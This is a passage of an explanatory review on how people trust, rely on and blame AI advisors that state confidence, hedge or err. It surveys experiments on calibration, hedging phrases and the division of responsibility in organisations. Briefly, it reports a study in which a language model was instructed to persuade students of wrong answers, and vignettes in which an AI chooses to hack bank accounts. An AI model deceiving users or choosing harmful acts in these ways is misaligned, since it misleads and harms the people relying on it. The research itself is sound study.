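| The advisor, without AI | 6.36 | 4.39 |
| The AI, at the advisor's request | 6.10 | 4.89 |
| The AI, automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 |

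The advisor seems to have lost less when the AI stepped in, but the differences between the three arrangements weren't statistically significant. With only 22 to 29 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

Trust in the AI assistant didn't change significantly when the human advisor made a mistake or when the assistant caught one. People lost some trust in the advisor and assistant as a team, though less consistently than they lost trust in the advisor. Kim and colleagues suggest that people continue to hold the human they deal with responsible, even when an AI does part of the work. They infer this from trust ratings and didn't ask people who was responsible or to blame.

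The experiment doesn't show that people forgive machines more than humans, because the human advisor lost trust for a mistake and the AI made none. To compare forgiveness, researchers would need another version in which the AI approves an invalid course and the human catches it. The experiment is more informative about whether people give a machine credit for correcting an error. If they don't trust it more afterward, an AI that later makes a mistake may have built up little goodwill.

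Language models may also produce answers that favour humans. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) asked several models to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm. All rated the human higher, with gaps ranging from about 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B. This is a reason for caution about using models' answers in place of human participants, though these models are old and their ratings are not evidence of how people react.

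### Whether stated confidence changes the gap

Stated confidence could narrow or widen the gap between how people judge humans and machines. A 90% forecast implies that one such forecast in ten should fail, which might correct the inflated expectations found in Study 3b. But people who expect a machine to calculate exactly may take its 90% more literally than a human's and feel more misled when the forecast is wrong.

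The experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Kim and their colleagues can't settle this. The forecasters in the 2015 experiments gave a percentile or rank without a probability, and Kim and colleagues' assistant gave corrections without a stated confidence level. Kim and colleagues think this may be one reason trust in the assistant didn't rise, since people may have seen it as carrying out a procedure rather than making a judgment.

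Logg and colleagues gave some participants advice in the form of probabilities. One piece of advice put the chance of sanctions by the end of 2016 in response to a cyber attack at 12%. The sanctions came on 29 December, so the advice was fairly confident and wrong, with a Brier score of 0.77. Some participants had read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from human forecasters. But the researchers were studying how people use advice before the outcome is known, so they didn't ask afterwards whether people blamed one source more than the other.

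Admitting uncertainty may not remove people's reluctance to use a machine. The 288 people who predicted test results were all told the model's average error at the start. Among those who had to either accept its forecasts unchanged or not use them at all, 68% still chose their own. Because everyone was told about the error, there was no comparison group to show whether the warning helped, and it may have reduced the reluctance somewhat. Gaertig and Simmons found that confidence intervals slightly increased the use of both statistical and human advice, but their participants never saw the advice turn out to be wrong.

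A direct test would give people the same forecast from a human or an AI, stated with either 60% or 90% confidence, and then show them that it was wrong. It would measure blame separately from reliance. If being 90% confident rather than 60% confident increased the penalty more for the AI than for the human, people would be judging overconfidence more harshly in machines. If the increase were the same for both, findings about confident human advisors would apply to AI more than research on algorithm aversion suggests.

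## How users respond when an AI states its confidence and errs

Several experiments have come close to such a test, though they measured reliance or trust rather than blame. In most, people worked with a simulated AI, which let the researchers control how often it was right and how confident it seemed.

### A betting game with confident errors

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran a 60-round betting game. In each round, participants saw a question, an AI's answer and the AI's confidence as a percentage. They said whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers or look them up.

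One group saw only normal answers, which were right 70% of the time. The AI's confidence was 45–85% when it was right and 20–55% when it was wrong. The researchers call this calibrated, but strictly the AI was underconfident, because every answer above 55% was right. A participant who accepted every answer above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of all answers correctly. Another group saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with a confidence of 70–100%, then 45 more normal ones.

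After the five confident errors, people bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the group that saw none. Comparing each person's bets before and after the errors shows a smaller drop of 1.4 cents. People also judged the AI correctly less often, 78% of the time instead of 89%.

A low bet means that the participant no longer knew what to make of the AI's stated confidence. It doesn't show that they distrusted the AI's answers, because they could bet the full 10 cents that the AI was wrong.

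Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Change in each person's bets | Average bet up to round 40 | Average bet after round 40 | Correct judgments up to round 40 | Correct judgments after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
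| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

A single confident error had no reliable effect. Five errors reduced bets the most, and bets had still not recovered after at least 25 normal answers, although by then people were judging the AI almost as accurately as the group that had seen no errors. Betting less cost them money, because a correct judgment won as much as an incorrect one lost, so someone who was right 90% of the time would have won most by betting the full 10 cents.

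Nine errors reduced bets less than five did but damaged people's judgment more. Perhaps some participants decided that high confidence meant a wrong answer, and confidently bet on that even after the AI went back to normal. From about round 19, people who had seen nine errors won 118 cents on average, compared with 207 cents for those who had seen none.

Some lasting suspicion was reasonable. By round 15, a typical participant in the five-error group had seen the AI give about three right answers and five wrong ones with a stated confidence of 70% or more. Even by the end, about a quarter of the answers they had seen at that level had been wrong, and they couldn't know whether the fault would return.

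Another group saw five correct answers in which the AI stated only 10–40% confidence, in place of the confident errors. These underconfident answers lowered people's bets less than the confident errors did, but lowered their winnings almost as much. People won an average of 5.2 cents per round when they saw only normal answers, 4.2 cents after the underconfident answers and 4.0 cents after the confident errors.

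Users' distrust also carried over from one subject to another. When the AI was confidently wrong only about trivia or only about mathematics, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and 0.53 cents on the other. Doubts about the confident witness in Tenney and colleagues' study carried over similarly.

### Overconfidence that people don't notice

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found almost the opposite. In their first experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs. They chose one of three options, saw an AI's suggestion and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

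The 80% AI overstated its confidence by ten percentage points, but only 26% of the people who used it recognised that it was overconfident. Overall, its users trusted it as much as other people trusted the well-calibrated AI, and they followed its wrong advice more often, 41% of the time compared with 28%. As a result, the AI improved their accuracy by only 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the well-calibrated one.

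The main reason for the difference is probably feedback. In the betting game, people learned about every error immediately, while Li and colleagues' participants got no feedback on the AI's answers in this experiment, so they couldn't penalise errors they didn't know about.

Large exaggerations of confidence are also easier to notice than small ones. Five wrong answers in a row at 70–100% confidence are hard to overlook. But if stated confidence exceeds accuracy by ten points, even someone with complete records would need the results of about 84 answers before the gap exceeded two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

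In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues gave feedback after every practice question and also told participants whether the AI was overconfident. This time, 74% recognised the overconfidence. Their average trust in the AI's predictions was 4.4, compared with 5.2 in the first experiment. They followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its good advice, so they were no more accurate. Because participants received both the feedback and the warning, the experiment can't show what feedback alone would have done.

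*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested feedback without a warning. Its 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI thought was most common and how confident it was, and judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue. With an overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of answers correctly in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

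This AI was right half the time, but its stated confidence averaged about 69%, so it was more overconfident than Li and colleagues' AI. Its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants only had to learn to reject answers given with less than about 75% confidence. Stanciu and Fiser's participants also got feedback every time, but they failed to correct for a smaller degree of overconfidence when choosing between two advisors.

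Li and Steyvers's participants also had more trouble learning the pattern when higher confidence meant that the AI was *less* likely to be right. In that group, 44% of people judged fewer than 60% of the later answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of people in the other groups.

### Conversations with an advisor that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of feedback by randomly deciding who received it. In the third experiment, 420 students answered two-option questions on science, logic and probability. About half then discussed five of the questions with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth, it always argued for the wrong answer to a question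 that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average.

| Model's record on the first four questions | Followed its false advice, with feedback | Followed its false advice, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the rates at which people followed a model that had been wrong four times and one that had been right four times did not differ significantly (48% and 38%). Feedback protected people from the model that had been wrong, but it also made them vulnerable to the one that had been right. After that model had been right four times, two-thirds of people followed its advice and gave up an answer they had been nearly certain of.

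The other students saw only a one-line hint stating the answer. With feedback, 25% followed a false hint if the earlier hints had been right, and 6% if the earlier hints had been wrong. Conversation therefore made false advice much more persuasive than a one-line hint did.

People were even easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had answered with little confidence. On that question, the model that had been wrong four times persuaded 61% of people who had received feedback and 89% of those who hadn't. The 61% were aware of its record, rating how often it had been wrong at an average of 5.6 on a seven-point scale.

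Participants were much less sure why the model had been wrong. They rated honest error and deliberate deception about equally likely, at 5.7 and 5.9, although the researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. This uncertainty could affect blame, which in Malle and colleagues' path model depends partly on whether the harm was intentional.

In the fourth experiment, some people talked to a language model and others to another participant, and everyone got feedback. The researchers called both simply "an advisor", though 94% of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. People ended up agreeing with the model 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. These figures include questions on which the advisor had agreed with them from the start. On the last question, where the advisor always disagreed, its record made a difference only for the model:

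| Advisor's record on the first four questions | Followed the model | Followed the human |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 90% | 51% |
| Right half the time | 55% | 45% |

Errors therefore reduced the model's influence more than the human's, as research on algorithm aversion would predict, but the model with a poor record was still no less persuasive than the human. People may not have trusted the machine more, since its messages were about four times as long and the human advisors often had to argue for answers they themselves had rejected. Jones and colleagues also didn't vary how much confidence either advisor expressed, so the experiments can't show how much of the model's influence came from sounding sure.

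Feedback can also make people too suspicious. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) asked doctors to diagnose 30 written cases with a simulated AI that stated its confidence accurately. The doctors learned the right diagnosis after each case and then rated their trust in the AI. When they disagreed with the AI on the next case, they accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses if their trust was high and 8% if it was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The study didn't assign doctors to levels of trust, so some of this may reflect differences between trusting and sceptical doctors.

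### What hedging phrases do

Li and colleagues' AI used percentages, but chatbots usually express doubt in words, and the wording strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), only 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 88% for "I'm sure it's". Each experiment had only 25 people, so small differences between phrases mean little. For example, "I'm pretty sure it's" scored 52%, a difference of only four people from "I'm fairly sure it's".

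Hedges have less effect when people can see more than a bare answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most had help from a fictional AI search engine, which gave an explanation and links but was right only half the time. For some participants, the researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" to half of its answers, chosen at random.

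People who saw these hedges agreed with the AI 75% of the time, compared with 81% for those who saw none. They also answered more questions correctly, 73% compared with 64%. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

The first-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". But people rated its trustworthiness about the same, at 3.86 and 3.90.

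Random hedges can encourage people to check an AI's answers, even though they don't indicate which answers are wrong. Participants said they searched the internet themselves on 34% of the questions where the AI hedged in the first person, compared with 23% where it didn't. A hedge raised their accuracy from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 92% to 89% when the AI was right. By a rough calculation from these figures, random hedges would raise people's overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 74% of the time and lower it if the AI were right more often. With the impersonal wording, the threshold would be about 57%.

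Kim, Liao and colleagues also asked 186 people why the system had hedged. Most (102) thought it could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few thought it was trying to avoid responsibility in case it was wrong. If many users interpreted hedges that way, hedging could attract blame instead of deflecting it.

A hedge can help people identify errors only if it reflects the model's internal confidence, which its ordinary answers largely fail to convey. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models and people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Its measure was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between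 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right scored only about 0.59 to 0.60.

In further experiments, the researchers had the models write explanations in tones ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases in which the tone happened to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But on the multiple-choice questions, where people also gave their own answers, matching the tone didn't make those answers more accurate. Most participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, and unlike Kim, Liao and colleagues' participants, they had no links to check. The experiments also used old models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o).

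### Hedges in the wrong place

Hedging on the wrong answers can cancel out the benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it from a set the person can't see. In the study, 210 people viewed recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept each of the AI's moves. The AI had picked the right piece 36% of the time.

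Different groups saw different versions of the AI's messages. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the share of moves that people would have handled well, by accepting a right move or not accepting a wrong one.

| AI's message | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Handled well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
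| With the description, and hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With the description, and hedges where the model was unsure | 60% | 50% | 54% |

The researchers placed the well-aimed hedges themselves, on about half of the wrong moves. People accepted 34% of the wrong moves with a hedge and 59% of the same moves without one. They accepted about as many right moves as before.

The model's own hedges did worse because they were poorly targeted at wrong moves. The researchers asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge when the probability was spread over many pieces. Of the 42 hedged moves, 29 (about 69%) were wrong and 13 were right. Since 64% of all moves were wrong, hedging at random would have been almost as accurate. Acceptance of the 13 right moves fell from 87% without the hedge to 49% with it. Acceptance of the 29 wrong moves fell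 less, from 57% to 41%, and that fall was not statistically significant. The researchers report no significance test for the larger fall, and across all right moves the evidence for a fall was only suggestive.

A missing hedge may also mislead people. They accepted 62% of the wrong moves that the model had failed to hedge, compared with 56% of wrong moves when no moves carried hedges. The difference is small and may be due to chance, but it makes sense, since people who expect a warning when the AI is unsure may take the lack of one as a sign of confidence.

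Misplaced hedges do more harm when an AI is usually right. If the AI had been right on 90% of moves and people had reacted the same way, its hedges would have reduced the share of moves handled well from 75% to 59%.

Models can often target their hedges better than this. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), their confidence typically separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.70–0.85 on realistic factual questions. But even at that level, an AI that hedges on most of its errors will also hedge on many right answers. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds its least confident answers would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

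### Blame remains untested

None of these experiments measured whom people blamed when the AI was wrong. A search found no study that varied both the confidence and the format of an AI's advice, revealed the outcome and then measured blame. A few studies have measured blame or responsibility after people acted on a machine's advice, or in other cases involving AI, but they did not vary stated confidence, and their results are mixed.

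In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people blamed robots more than humans for their moral advice. The difference was clear when the advice was not to act (average ratings of 5.26 for robots and 3.39 for humans) but uncertain when the advice was to act. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found that when someone followed selfish advice, people assigned very slightly more responsibility to a human advisor than to an AI (37.8 compared with 35.7). The first study measured blame and the second measured responsibility, which people may treat differently, and neither concerned forecasts.

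In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated an AI as more of a cause than a human involved in the same case (73 compared with 60), but blamed the two about equally (65 and 62). If the same is true of forecasts, evidence that a confident AI had more influence on a decision wouldn't by itself show that people will blame it more.

Users may also blame themselves. *Following wrong suggestions* (2019), a preliminary study, found that people blamed themselves less after following a computer's wrong suggestion than after following a human's. It doesn't establish whether they blamed the computer more or just felt less regret.

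The evidence on reliance suggests that overconfidence could increase the total amount of blame by leading more people to follow wrong advice. If users in general behaved like Li and colleagues' participants, nearly one and a half times as many would follow wrong advice from an overconfident AI as from a well-calibrated one. Total blame would then be higher even if each of them blamed the overconfident AI no more than they would have blamed a calibrated one.

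This also makes blame difficult to measure. Researchers could let people decide whether to follow an AI's forecast, then ask those who followed a wrong one how much they blame the AI. The people who follow "I'm not sure, but the parts will probably arrive" are likely to be more trusting, or more desperate, than those who follow "There is a 90% chance that the parts will arrive", so any difference in blame could come from the people rather than the wording. Fixing the decision in advance, as Collins and Mandel did, removes this problem but leaves out any harm that a hedge prevents. Researchers would need to run both versions and ask separately about the AI, its developer, the deployer and the user.

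## How organisations assign responsibility for a failed forecast

Someone who follows a wrong forecast from a chatbot usually judges it alone and from memory. An organisation may have written records of the advice and of how earlier forecasts turned out. It also has several people it could blame, such as the analyst who made the forecast, the manager who approved it and the official who acted on it. Those who assign the blame often have their own reputations to protect. Much of what researchers know about this comes from studying intelligence agencies, whose failures lead to public inquiries. That work concerns human analysts, while the evidence on AI comes from experiments about imaginary workplaces.

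### Blame for misses and for false alarms

Critics faulted American intelligence agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for inferring too much from the evidence when they concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011), call this pattern "accountability ping-pong". After a miss, an agency starts to issue warnings on weaker evidence. The resulting false alarms give it a reputation for crying wolf, so it demands stronger evidence until it misses something again.

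These changes reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Suppose an agency scores each authoritarian regime for signs of instability. Scores follow a bell curve, and unstable regimes average one standard deviation higher than stable ones. The agency warns about every regime that scores above a cut-off, measured here in standard deviations above the average for stable regimes. The figures are invented because nobody knows how well real agencies do.

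| Cut-off for a warning | Unstable regimes that get a warning | Stable regimes that get a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.0 | 84% | 50% |
| 1.0, with better analysis (averages 1.5 apart) | 69% | 16% |

An agency that moves down the first three rows catches more unstable regimes but raises more false alarms. Only the last row improves on the first, because the agency has become better at telling stable regimes from unstable ones. Tetlock and Mellers argue that critics who respond to the latest error push agencies to move the cut-off when they should be improving their analysis.

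Critics also know how events turned out. People who know an outcome tend to exaggerate how foreseeable it was and struggle to recall how likely they had thought it was beforehand. Political partisans accept weaker evidence for claims they like than for claims they dislike. Tetlock and Mellers therefore expect critics to blame an agency for being wrong more readily than they praise it for careful reasoning.

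A sensible agency in this position, they argue, will write reports that are as informative as honesty requires but as hard to prove false as possible. In their invented example, an agency writes that North Korea will "quite likely" continue its threats, but that a change of leader raises "the possibility of sharp policy shifts" towards either confrontation or conciliation. The agency could then claim to have foreseen almost anything North Korea did next. They treat George Tenet, the CIA director who called the case about Iraq's weapons a "slam dunk", as a rare exception.

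### Whether vagueness protects an agency

Friedman's historical review of perceived intelligence failures, in *War and Chance*, suggests that vague wording and overstating the worst case often don't spare analysts from criticism.

Vague wording failed to protect the Joint Chiefs after the Bay of Pigs. Their report had given the invasion only a "fair chance", yet Kennedy later complained to an aide that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". According to Friedman, the general who wrote "fair chance" was still troubled fifteen years later that he hadn't insisted on figures. If the report had put the odds at three in ten, Kennedy might have cancelled the invasion. If he had gone ahead anyway, he would have found it harder to say nobody had warned him.

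A review of perceived failures can show that vagueness doesn't always protect forecasters from blame, but not how often it does, because the review omits forecasts so vague that nobody noticed they were wrong. To estimate that frequency, a historian would need a sample of vague and precise forecasts chosen without regard to whether anyone complained about them.

The CIA officer who reviewed Friedman's book found it "curiously devoid" of the competition and politics involved in making foreign policy. Decisions also depend on existing commitments, bureaucratic infighting, domestic politics and personal quirks, so a better estimate of uncertainty helps policymakers but doesn't determine what they do. The reviewer adds that policymakers, like everyone else, remember their own history flatteringly, which weakens Friedman's use of presidents' complaints as evidence.

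Kennedy's complaint is open to this objection because a president who had approved a disastrous invasion had good reason to remember his advisers as more encouraging than they were. A written "30%" would have limited what he could claim about the report, but he could still have blamed the chiefs for not objecting more forcefully. If the reviewer is right, blame may depend less on how a forecast is worded than on who has the power to give the accepted account of the failure. The reviewer still recommends the book and hopes it will stop analysts from instinctively avoiding numbers.

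### Judging process and judging accuracy

Organisations can avoid blaming people for bad luck by asking whether they followed a sound process. Tetlock and Mellers describe how managers in American intelligence rate analysts against official standards of good reasoning. This protects a careful analyst whose 90% forecast fails, but only if the standards are good and managers apply them fairly. Managers might give higher ratings to analysts they agree with. Tetlock and Mellers propose checking whether the analysts with the best ratings also make the most accurate forecasts. They also found no evidence in 2011 that the techniques for avoiding bias that all trainees had to learn were effective.

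To judge accuracy, an organisation needs clearly defined events, numerical probabilities and many forecasts. Agencies have objected that the events they deal with are unique, so there are no past frequencies to consult. Tetlock and Mellers take this objection seriously, but reply that an agency can still score an analyst's forecasts of many different events together.

Good calibration is easier to achieve in some professions than in others. Tetlock and Mellers list weather forecasters among the few groups that research has found to be well calibrated, and physicians among the many that are overconfident. They also cite Kahneman and Klein's argument that people develop better judgment when they get prompt feedback on problems that recur. A weather service learns every day whether it rained, while an agency that forecasts who will take power in North Korea may wait years to find out whether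 it was right.

A company that uses an AI to predict deliveries is in much the same position as the weather service. Suppose the company has logged 200 separate forecasts that gave a shipment a 90% chance of arriving on time, and only 160 of those shipments did. A calibrated assistant would almost never do so badly, since the hit rate of 80% is more than four standard errors below 90%. The company could then fault the assistant for general overconfidence without relying on the one delivery that lost it a customer. If 180 shipments had arrived on time, the log would be good evidence in the assistant's defence.

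### What accuracy records might reveal

Most national security bureaucracies don't keep systematic records of their accuracy. Friedman notes that American intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted collecting this data because it could expose analysts to excessive criticism. But without it, analysts can't learn how overconfident they are, and an agency has little evidence to defend a good analyst who was unlucky.

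The survey of 1,894 officials described earlier gives some idea of what the agencies might find. Friedman ran it at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023, and each official estimated the probability that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by always answering 50%. Some 16% did worse than they could have expected to by choosing probabilities at random.

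The officials knew something about the subjects, because the statements they thought more likely were more often true. But their overconfidence roughly cancelled out that knowledge, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every judgment less certain. They were especially prone to believing false statements. Their 90% estimates were too high by 33 percentage points, while their 10% estimates were too low by 22.

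The officials gave a random subset of their answers in phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" instead of numbers, and they were similarly overconfident in both formats. An organisation that bans percentages may therefore make overconfidence harder to see without reducing it.

Brief feedback helped a little. Before the survey, 689 officials spent an average of two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average score was 0.274 (lower is better), compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who didn't get this feedback. The improvement was statistically significant, but even the officials who got the feedback did worse than if they had always answered 50%.

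An agency's finished reports may be more cautious than its officials' intuitions. Friedman cites a study in which Mandel and Barnes found that 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit were systematically underconfident. Miller found that 199 American judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but became more accurate over time. Stastny and Lehner found that 99 American forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

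Fear of blame could explain the Canadian result, and some scholars think professional cultures discourage analysts from taking risks. Careful review by colleagues could also explain it, as could differences between the people and questions in the two studies. Whatever the cause, too much caution also worsens an agency's Brier scores.

### When an AI is part of the team

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found that people held an employee more responsible for a shared mistake when the employee's partner was an AI than when it was another human. This is surprising because an AI might seem an easy target for blame, since it can't defend itself and many people already distrust it.

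In four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI. An investigation found that the team had made an error but didn't establish which member had caused it. Participants rated the employee's share of the responsibility from 0 to 100. In some versions they imagined being that employee, and in others they judged as observers.

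| Study | Who judged | The team's error | Responsibility when paired with an AI | Responsibility when paired with a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee | Discrimination | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | An observer | Falsified financial details | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | An observer | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | The employee | Loans people couldn't repay | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | The employee | Discrimination | 56 | 45 |
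| 4 | An observer | Discrimination | 64 | 55 |

In Study 2, observers divided responsibility between the employee and the partner on a scale that ran from all the employee's to all the partner's. They split it almost evenly when both were human, as they should when nothing distinguishes the two, but gave the employee about 65 points when the partner was an AI. They did so whether the error had led to unaffordable loans or only to overtime for another department.

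People who imagined being the employee rated their own responsibility below the midpoint of the scale when their partner was human, in all three studies that asked them. When the partner was an AI, they rated it slightly below the midpoint in Study 1 and moderately above it in Studies 3 and 4. This difference may partly arise because people are less able, or less willing, to shift responsibility onto an AI than onto a colleague.

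Nyilasy and colleagues think the main reason is that people believe an AI has little freedom to act outside the limits its makers and employers set. In Study 2, participants rated the human as more autonomous than the AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for about 44% of the effect. But participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The researchers found no support for two other explanations: that AI threatens employees' sense of their own worth, and that people think AI lacks the mental abilities to be responsible.

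The researchers didn't preregister the studies, and they measured responsibility, which people can assign without blaming anyone. The AI didn't state how confident it was. The results show how people divide responsibility when they don't know who made the mistake. People in organisations often don't know, though this is less likely where someone has logged the AI's advice.

### When people know who decided

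People blame an AI more when they know it chose the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* used stories in which a person and an AI contributed to a theft from bank accounts. Participants rated the blame each deserved from 0 to 100. The near-equal blame reported earlier was an average over three versions of the story, and blame differed sharply between them. Those versions are the first three in this table, and the last two come from a later experiment that swapped the roles.

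| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|
| The human told the AI to hack the accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The human told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |
| The AI told the human to hack the accounts | 57 | 87 |
| The AI told the human to make money, and the human chose hacking | 25 | 94 |

The last two versions are the closest to advice, because the AI gave an instruction and a human carried it out. The human got most of the blame in both, but the AI got more than twice as much blame when it named the harmful act as when it didn't. If forecasts work similarly, an AI that says "you don't need a second supplier" would draw more blame than one that gives a 60% chance of on-time delivery and leaves the decision to the firm. However, both versions involved deliberate theft, whereas an advisor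 that makes a bad forecast normally intends no harm.

Another experiment added the AI's developer, which had either ignored worrying test results or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft in both cases. Adding the developer hardly changed how they judged the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, most clearly when the AI had chosen to hack the accounts. Blame therefore seems to shift between developers and users more than between either of them and the AI. A bank or hospital might deflect some blame by pointing to the developer of a badly tested system. This may not work if the developer was careful and the system's 90% forecasts fail one time in ten, as expected.

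How people divide blame between humans and machines also seems to vary by industry. The same paper cites research by Qiao and colleagues in which people judged humans and AI about equally in healthcare. It also cites a study by Stuart and Kneer, set in agriculture, in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation that made the same decision.

Telling the public that "the AI made a mistake" may not satisfy them, because many people hold the humans behind the software responsible. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies from a chatbot, and to say how much control and responsibility chatbots have for what they do, and why. About 39% of the explanations described chatbots as code that only follows its programming, and 31% pointed to the humans who build or use them. Some participants distinguished between the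 code, the programmer and the company.

Participants judging a chatbot's apologies usually preferred one that explained the error. When they rejected an explanatory apology, about 12% of their reasons were that it made excuses or shifted the blame. After the chatbot made a biased career suggestion, they preferred an apology that acknowledged the harm to one that mentioned biased training data. An organisation that blames its model's training data for a failed forecast might face the same reaction, though these participants did not judge apologies from companies.

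### What a recorded probability does to blame

Suppose the firm's managers check the log and find that the assistant gave the late shipment a 60% chance of arriving on time. Whether this shifts the fault to the employee who promised the goods depends on the stakes. A precaution that costs *c* and prevents a loss of *L* is worth paying for, on average, whenever the chance of the loss is greater than *c*/*L*.

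If a second supplier would have cost 1,000 dollars and losing the customer would cost 5,000, the employee should have paid for one whenever the chance of a delay was above 20%. The assistant had put that chance at 40%, so the employee took a bad risk despite a clear warning. If the assistant had instead forecast a 90% chance of on-time delivery, the employee would have acted reasonably, because the forecast chance of a delay would have been only 10%. The forecast would then be at fault only if 90% was too high.

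But if losing the customer costs 50,000 dollars, the precaution was worth paying for at any chance of delay above 2%, so the employee was wrong to skip it even after a forecast of 90%. If the forecast was logged only as "probably", the log can't settle any of this, because the employee can say that the word sounded like 90% and the developer can reply that it meant 60%.

A fair-minded manager might reason this way, but real managers may not. Neither the loan studies nor the theft studies varied the AI's stated confidence, though they do suggest that a recorded 90% would help the employee only partly. The record would show that the AI supplied the mistaken estimate, which was unclear in the loan studies. But in the theft stories, the person who carried out the AI's instruction still got most of the blame.

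Tetlock and Mellers argue that if agencies gave probabilities and scored them in a way that treats false alarms and misses equally, analysts would be responsible only for accuracy. Elected officials would have to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Tetlock and Mellers call this a "hot-potato task" that politicians may not want. Few would admit to tolerating even a small chance of missing a radiological attack on an American city, yet tolerating none would mean accepting endless false alarms. Politicians might therefore prefer the existing system, in which they can blame the agencies. If managers think the same way, they may prefer an AI that gives vague advice because it is easier to blame afterwards.

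To make the system acceptable to both sides, Tetlock and Mellers suggest scores that weight the two kinds of error differently. Officials who think even a 1% chance of a missed threat is intolerable could argue publicly for a heavier penalty on misses, but they couldn't press analysts to raise their estimates.

A company could decide in advance what chance of delay justifies a second supplier. Otherwise, once the parts are late, hindsight may make even the 10% chance of delay implied by a 90% forecast of on-time delivery look like a warning the employee should have acted on.

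## How courts and jurors treat confident errors, hedges and disclaimers

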